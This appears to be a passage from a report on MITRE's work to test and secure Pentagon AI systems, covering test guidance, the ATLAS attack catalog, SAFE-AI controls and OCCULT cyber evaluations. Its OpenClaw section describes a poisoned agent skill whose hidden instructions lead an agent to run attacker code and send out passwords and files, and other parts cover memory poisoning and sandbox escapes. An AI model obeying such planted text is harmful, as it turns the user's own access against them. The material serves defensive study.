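A "no" answer means the testers have more to find out, but it does not fail the system. Suppose an enemy repaints its vehicles and an image recognizer stops identifying them. If the program has planned for a replacement model, the testers can study the plan. Otherwise, they need a live test to see whether anyone can retrain and replace the model, and whether doing so would delay operations.

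This is a sensible way to use limited testing time, but it favors programs with good paperwork. A program whose written procedure doesn't work may face only an expert's review, while a program with no procedure has to give a demonstration. Testers would need to check at least some of the "yes" answers in practice. Pomales and Charnetzki call the metric quantitative, but their worked examples produce recommendations rather than scores, so the examples don't show how to compare two systems.

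The slides' definition of trustworthiness is also too narrow for their purpose. It comes from a glossary by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers how well a system can be expected to protect people's privacy and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A tank recognizer that kept its data secure but mistook buses for tanks could meet this definition. The slides also cite NIST's broader list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which includes safety and reliability, and the checklist itself goes well beyond information security. But a program that relied on the definition could miss the most dangerous failures.

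In September 2025, two years after the search for pilot programs began, Pomales and Charnetzki were still asking for partners to validate the recommendations. They expect the metric to make testing faster and more repeatable but report no trial that shows this.

### Who wrote the Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense's developmental test office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. The guidebook names no individual authors, but IDA seems to have had a larger part in it than MITRE. Two IDA researchers, Jordan and Sparrow, presented the guidebook that June in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* and asked readers to send ideas for the next edition to an IDA address.

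The guidebook cites four IDA documents, on trust in AI, autonomous decisions, human-machine teams and software development, but only one MITRE report, the 2023 test recommendations. It shares several of that report's main ideas, such as involving testers early, making requirements testable and using contracts to get information from suppliers. The citation shows that the office used MITRE's work, but other organizations were giving similar advice, so these ideas may not have come from MITRE.

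The guidebook concentrates on machine learning, because testers can treat older AI that follows human-written rules as ordinary software. It recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that certain failures cannot occur, so testers can skip some of the tests for those failures. On contracts, Jordan and Sparrow advise programs to decide early what evidence they want, because the government has to pay for access to a supplier's intellectual property, and recording equipment on a drone or vehicle adds weight and uses space and power.

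The guidebook is voluntary. Jordan and Sparrow explain that Pentagon instructions set out what programs must do, while guidebooks describe how to do it. The test office states on its web page that formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI is not yet available, and it refers readers to the guidebook in the meantime. Some of the guidebook's practices are mandatory for other reasons. For example, a separate instruction already requires programs to check that their data and models are suitable for the intended use.

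The first edition leaves the testing of generative AI mostly to a later one. MITRE has been working on this gap for the same office. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, examine language models that search a collection of documents before answering. They reduce the possible hazards to six scenarios:

- A malicious user gets the system to produce harmful content.
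- A user does something unauthorized with it.
- An innocent question produces unacceptable content.
- Nobody notices a poor answer.
- A user notices a poor answer but cannot correct it.
- A user trusts the system too much or too little.

Experts rate how likely each scenario is and how badly it would affect the mission. In the fictional case of an analyst studying business competitors, a poor answer that goes unnoticed rates highest on both. Testers who have only the complete system can watch whether users catch the errors, while those with access to its components can also measure whether the search found the right documents and whether the answer was faithful to them. Fitting the tests to the available access is useful when a supplier won't let the government inspect its model. Charnetzki and Pomales were still piloting the method and give no results from a real military system.

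### Guidance for buyers

MITRE also advises the officials who buy these systems. Its AiDA (Acquisition in the Digital Age) website collects guidance on defense purchasing, including on AI. Organizations can use the MITRE AI Maturity Model to assess their readiness to adopt AI in areas such as strategy, data, technology and responsible use. Public evidence that either has changed a Pentagon purchase is hard to find. In 2016 MITRE tried a more practical approach, a prize challenge for systems that detect and stop small drones.

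It is hard to tell whether programs that follow MITRE's advice buy better systems than those that ignore it, partly because agencies have been poor at recording what they learn. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which covers 13 purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies, recommends that agencies collect lessons and apply them to later purchases.

The written rules have gaps too. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They worked through the planning stage for a hypothetical AI system that recommends targets, checking whether official documents told the system's managers what to do. They did the same for an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

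For the targeting system, only testing received explicit guidance, and only when the managers also consulted CDAO's supplementary documents. Guidance was partial in four other areas:

- **Data:** Programs must plan for data rights and protection, but no rule sets minimum standards for recording the data's origins or checking its labels.
- **Cybersecurity and traceability:** Security rules are strong, but programs need not link each release to the exact data and model behind it.
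- **Maintenance:** The documents call for monitoring, but only partly specify when a drop in performance should lead to retraining.
- **Human oversight:** General principles exist, but they are not built into the pathway's reviews and decisions.

The flight planner had fewer problems because it used established data and predictable software. This suggests that much of the trouble is specific to AI rather than a general fault of the pathway. If the targeting system failed, its managers might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software attack, corrupted training data or a compromised model.

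MITRE's cards would fill part of this gap, since they record where the data came from and which tests apply to which model, but programs have to choose to ask for them. Lugo and Davis's list of the main documents for software programs includes CDAO's test guidance but neither MITRE's recommendations nor the February 2025 guidebook. The omissions may only reflect how they chose the documents, but a busy program office could miss the same ones. The study is also limited because one analyst made all the ratings, the programs were fictional, and the analysis stopped before development began.

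### Coordination inside the Pentagon

GAO's October 2026 report on responsible AI shows how the Pentagon has struggled to put its guidance into practice. CDAO writes the central policies, but the military services and other parts of the department must carry them out. They are supposed to settle common problems through a working council. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on generative AI guidance.

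Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about good practices from others while setting up its own oversight. Oliverio reported that, as of April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's role and deal with its staff shortage, and the department agreed to both.

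In August 2025 the Pentagon placed CDAO under the research and engineering office, which is NSEC's primary sponsor and also contains the developmental test office. The two offices that write most of the guidance on testing AI now answer to the same official, which may make coordination easier. However, the January 2026 AI strategy sets new timelines for faster development, and testers who are brought in late have little chance to follow MITRE's advice to start early.

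### AI agents strain the tests

Agents such as those in Agent Network are harder to test because they choose their own sources, use tools and may remember earlier tasks. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. For example, the practices assume that testers can specify the inputs, that behavior is repeatable and that test results stay current.

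An agent that remembers earlier work can behave differently from the way it did in testing, even if nobody has changed its software. It may also call on tools or other agents that were not part of the test. Accurate test results may therefore be a poor guide to what the system will do in the field. Under the claims-based framework that MITRE wrote with CDAO, the argument connecting the evidence to the claim may fail even when the evidence is sound.

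Agents also pose problems for MITRE's newer guidance. In Charnetzki and Pomales's model, a person asks a question, the system answers and the person decides what to do, but an agent can take many steps before anyone sees a result. The trustworthiness metric's last assessment comes before the test strategy, so it would miss changes in an agent after deployment. The framework's maintenance phase suits agents better, though it would have to count an agent's growing memory as a change that calls for reassessment.

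Richard and colleagues conclude that testers cannot currently support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably. Testers may be able to support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission, obeys limits built into its software, or varies by a known amount between runs, but these also depend on methods that still need to mature. The researchers did not assess whether commanders could supervise agents effectively, which would require tests with people, and they warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight. They propose that where evidence is missing, approval to use a system should expire under set conditions and a named person or office should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

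## Attacks on AI systems and AI used in cyberattacks

An AI-enabled system can pass its tests and still fail when somebody attacks it, for example by tampering with its training data or hiding instructions in a document it will read. MITRE recommends that Pentagon programs check for such weaknesses, but testers first need to know the attacks. MITRE's main contribution in this area is ATLAS, a free public catalog of attacks on AI systems.

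MITRE has done much of this work through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense rather than through NSEC. The center is a privately funded nonprofit, according to MITRE (2024). Its partners on ATLAS are mostly companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. MITRE does not name the Department of Defense as a sponsor or user in its announcements of this work, but defense money could have funded ATLAS before the center's project on it began.

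### How ATLAS works

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its catalog of conventional cyberattacks, so security staff who know one can easily read the other. In ATLAS, tactics are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Techniques are ways to achieve those aims, and some have more specific sub-techniques. Case studies trace an attack from one technique to the next. Some of these attacks were real, and others were exercises by researchers or red teams, testers who act as attackers. Mitigations are measures that can stop a technique from working.

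The ATLAS catalog began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE developed with 12 industry and academic research groups. Microsoft and MITRE checked that the first entries worked against machine learning systems in use, according to *MITRE ATLAS Valuta*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. The early cases included the manipulation of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, and attacks on face recognition. In 2023, MITRE and Microsoft added attacks on generative AI. Microsoft also collaborated on Arsenal, an add-on that lets red teams carry out ATLAS techniques in Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating attackers.

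The catalog has grown several times over since its website opened in June 2021. The figures below come from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and, for 2026, the training organization EC-Council. EC-Council's total of 170 techniques appears to include sub-techniques.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | 13 | Not listed |
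| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 33 | 26 |
| About August 2026 | 16 | 170 | 57 | 35 |

Many of the recent additions concern AI agents. In September 2025 MITRE and Zenity, a company that secures agents, added techniques such as planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its settings, and using its own tools to send data out. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the center's Secure AI project then contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies in a phase that ended in April 2026. MITRE now updates the catalog every month.

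MITRE also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Readers can filter the catalog by these labels, which helps a security team with little time separate attacks that have worked only in research from those that attackers already use.

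### A poisoned add-on for an AI agent

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can perform tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. The investigation covered four incidents from roughly the previous two weeks, all carried out by security researchers.

In one case, researchers hid malicious instructions in a "skill", an add-on that users download to extend OpenClaw, and shared it in a public registry. They also exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. An agent that ran the skill could end up running an attacker's code, which could steal passwords or files. The agent already had access to the computer and could follow the instructions, so the skill did not need to break in.

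MITRE's table of techniques covers all four incidents together. These entries fit the poisoned skill:

| Attacker's aim (tactic) | Means (technique) | Evidence | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | Compromise software that the AI system depends on | Realized | Limit what the agent's tools may do |
| Run commands | Put instructions into text that the model reads | Demonstrated | Filter inputs and outputs, and stop untrusted text from triggering tools |
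| Obtain passwords | Collect them through the agent's tools | Demonstrated | Restrict the agent's permissions |
| Remove data | Send it out through the agent's tools | Realized | Have a person approve the action |

Breaking the attack into steps gives defenders several chances to stop it. Even if nobody notices the hidden instructions, an agent without access to the password store cannot leak the passwords. MITRE listed countermeasures as still under investigation for other OpenClaw techniques: malicious links, escapes from the agent's restricted environment, and changes to the agent's security settings.

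The investigation also shows how hard it is to judge likelihood from a catalog. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explained that the team looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. MITRE advised defenders to prioritize the techniques that appeared most often, and used an attack's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. But four incidents, all staged or discovered by researchers, are a weak basis for judging likelihood. They show what can work against OpenClaw, and perhaps what interests researchers, but provide little evidence of what a foreign military would try against a defense system.

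Attacks on AI systems do not always require techniques specific to AI. In the ShadowRay case, unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing access check in Ray, software that runs AI workloads across many computers. They stole sensitive information and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Security scans missed the gap because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature, and a team that defended only against attacks on models would have missed it too. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time.

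### Sharing incidents

Companies are often reluctant to publicize attacks on their systems, so a public catalog will miss many of them. In autumn 2024 MITRE's center launched AI Incident Sharing, which lets anyone report attacks and accidents confidentially through a public website. MITRE then considers the person's organization for membership in a trusted community that receives anonymized data about other incidents, which gives organizations a reason to report.

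A report can cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE based the format on STIX, a standard that security tools already use to exchange threat information. MITRE compares the scheme to the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities and a database the aviation industry uses to share safety information, both of which it operates.

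MITRE gave no figures for reports or members when it launched the scheme or in its May 2026 account of progress on ATLAS, so outsiders cannot tell whether the community is active. The scheme also has many rivals. Undated slides on NIST's website put the number of organizations involved in AI incident reporting at about 23. If each receives only a few reports, each may see too few to recognize a pattern.

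MITRE worked with Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, on the AI Risk Database, a public tool for looking up weaknesses in freely available models. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and it is unclear whether the database still runs. MITRE also joined the consortium that NIST set up in 2024 to develop ways to measure and improve AI safety.

### From threats to security controls

Federal agencies generally secure their computer systems with controls from a NIST catalog, Special Publication 800-53. A control is a requirement such as keeping logs or limiting who can change a file. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) linked the attacks in ATLAS to these controls. NIST had not yet adapted its catalog to AI, and the MITRE team feared that assessors used to ordinary software would overlook dangers specific to AI.

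SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the software platform, the model and the data. For each threat, assessors can look up which controls matter for each element. The team identified 100 controls that AI may affect and wrote questions for assessors to ask a system's owners.

One of the threats is the loss of a model, which happens when an attacker destroys or corrupts it. The corresponding ATLAS technique is eroding a model's integrity. The recommended controls for the environment include:

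- AC-03, which requires the system to enforce its rules on access
- AC-06, which limits people and programs to the access they need
- CM-07, which removes functions the system does not need

For the model itself, Kressel and colleagues add controls on logging and on who may change the software. Even with these controls, they say, an insider with legitimate access could damage the model, and some tampering might go unnoticed.

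They also warn that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owners must assume that the model now contains that information and protect it accordingly, because someone might extract the information by questioning the model. A military office therefore could not copy a model trained on secret reports to a less secure network as if it were ordinary software.

SAFE-AI's main advantage is that it fits into a process agencies already follow. It changes only three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management procedure: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. However, SAFE-AI's scope is narrow and excludes fairness, explainability and reliability.

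The report carries MITRE's usual notice that its views are not an official government position. It may also have been a stopgap, since by January 2026 NIST was circulating early drafts of its own selections of controls for AI systems (NIST, 2026). Agencies will probably prefer NIST's versions once they are final because the controls are NIST's.

### What a catalog can and cannot tell defenders

The best argument for ATLAS is that it gives a shared vocabulary to people who build AI and people who defend networks, who often describe the same problem in different words. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a review by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Rubinlake warns that ATLAS can itself become such an exercise if a team matches its defenses to the catalog without studying how its own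 system works. Both consultancies rate ATLAS as something to assess, which stops short of telling clients to adopt it.

MITRE's center found the same problem with ATT&CK when it studied the methods of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. Defenses could appear to cover most techniques while missing many of the ways to carry them out. This very likely applies to ATLAS too, because it has the same structure. For example, a defense listed as covering "prompt injection" may have stopped only the one version that somebody tried.

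The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares several frameworks and rates ATLAS as not covering content safety, meaning the prevention of harmful output. Cisco was promoting its own framework, which gets full marks in the comparison. The criticism is partly fair, but MITRE built ATLAS to describe what attackers do, and many harmful outputs involve no attacker. ATLAS does include some relevant countermeasures, such as training a model to follow content policies and monitoring its output.

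ATLAS's value as a common language also depends on how many people use it, and NIST has its own vocabulary. In November 2026, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI that focuses on agents, with comments due by December 18 (NIST, 2026). Two official-looking vocabularies could confuse the program offices that most need a common language, unless somebody maintains a clear translation between them.

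A catalog of known attacks cannot show that a system is safe, because the next attack may not be in it. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Monthly updates to ATLAS suit that approach, but they help a military program only if someone checks its system against the new entries. That check belongs in the maintenance phase of the assurance framework MITRE wrote with CDAO.

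### OCCULT and AI as the attacker

MITRE has also studied how attackers use AI against ordinary computer networks. Its Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing (OCCULT) framework measures how well language models can help with such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks* (2025) reports that MITRE started the project in spring 2024 and built on a decade of internal research. This suggests that OCCULT was MITRE's own initiative, not a Pentagon order.

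The team wanted something better than the usual tests, many of which gave models isolated puzzles from hacking competitions. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025), in *OCCULT*, tried three kinds of test:

| Test | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat Actor Competency Test | Answers multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods | DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90 percent correctly |
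| BloodHound test | Looks for routes an attacker could take through a made-up network | Models did worse as the tasks became more complex |
| CyberLayer | Acts as an attacker in a simulated network | Newer Llama and Mixtral models did markedly better than earlier ones |

The first test varies details such as user names in its questions so that models cannot rely on memorized answers. The second compares a model's answers with those of BloodHound, an open-source tool that maps attack routes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, scored 100 percent on a 30-question version of the first test, according to Cyber Security News, and 91.8 percent on a 183-question version, according to GBHackers (2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were close behind on the longer version. Both outlets report a score of 60 percent for Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, but they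 disagree about which test it was for.

Kouremetis and colleagues called these results preliminary. The highest scores came from the multiple-choice test, which measures knowledge of how attacks work. Carrying out an attack is much harder, and the simulation comes closer to testing that. Marissa Dotter, who leads AI engineering on the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that CyberLayer behaves like a real computer terminal, so the team can watch how a model uses tools and makes decisions. The team also wants to measure how a model adapts and how easily defenders could detect it.

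RAND's experiments suggest why knowledge scores are a poor guide to danger. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, researchers gave half their participants access to AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The AI made little statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack. These models were newer than DeepSeek-R1, which had done so well on MITRE's questions.

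A later, less reassuring RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026), found that the AI available in April had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. By November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their work, according to its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The targets included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure.

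In July 2025 Ukraine reported LameHug, malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 that used a language model to write its commands. Gianpaolo Russo, another member of MITRE's OCCULT team, called it "fairly primitive" because people still scripted the overall attack, and said that his team had already built a nearly identical prototype. He expected autonomous agents to follow and to free attackers from the limits of human attention.

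CISA found that the agents let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but with the same techniques and against the same weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion, which its technology chief quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). The centre added that cheap, capable open models keep the cost low.

Defenders can therefore still use MITRE's catalogs to describe what the agents do. MITRE has also begun to record AI in ATT&CK. The October 2026 version includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and new techniques that involve AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). But a catalog entry is the same whether an attacker tries a technique once a week or a thousand times an hour, so defenders cannot use it to judge how fast they need to respond.

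A test like OCCULT could measure that speed, but it would need to be harder. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, warns in *CyScenarioBench* that the leading models are gradually reaching the top of existing cyber benchmarks, so these benchmarks reveal less and less about real risk. It proposes testing models on whole scenarios, in which each step depends on earlier ones and the model has to act on incomplete information. MITRE's simulator already lets models act inside a network, so it is a better starting point for such tests than the multiple-choice questions that produced OCCULT's best-known score.
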